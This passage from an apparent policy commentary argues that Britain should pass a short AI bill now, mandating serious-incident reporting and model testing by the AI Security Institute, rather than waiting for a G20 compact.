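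The delay is hard to defend given Burnham's own view that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so they might not agree on the compact until the end of 2027. If Britain started on its bill then and took as long as California did, counting from SB 1047, the law would take effect in late 2029.

Britain could pass a short bill now that requires developers to report serious incidents and gives the AI Security Institute a right to test their models, instead of relying on the companies' goodwill for access. Ministers could set the thresholds later by regulation, in line with whatever the G20 agreed. This would give ministers a lot of discretion, because members of Parliament can usually only accept or reject such regulations, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. Parliament could limit the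 danger by making any restriction that ministers impose expire unless members voted to keep it.
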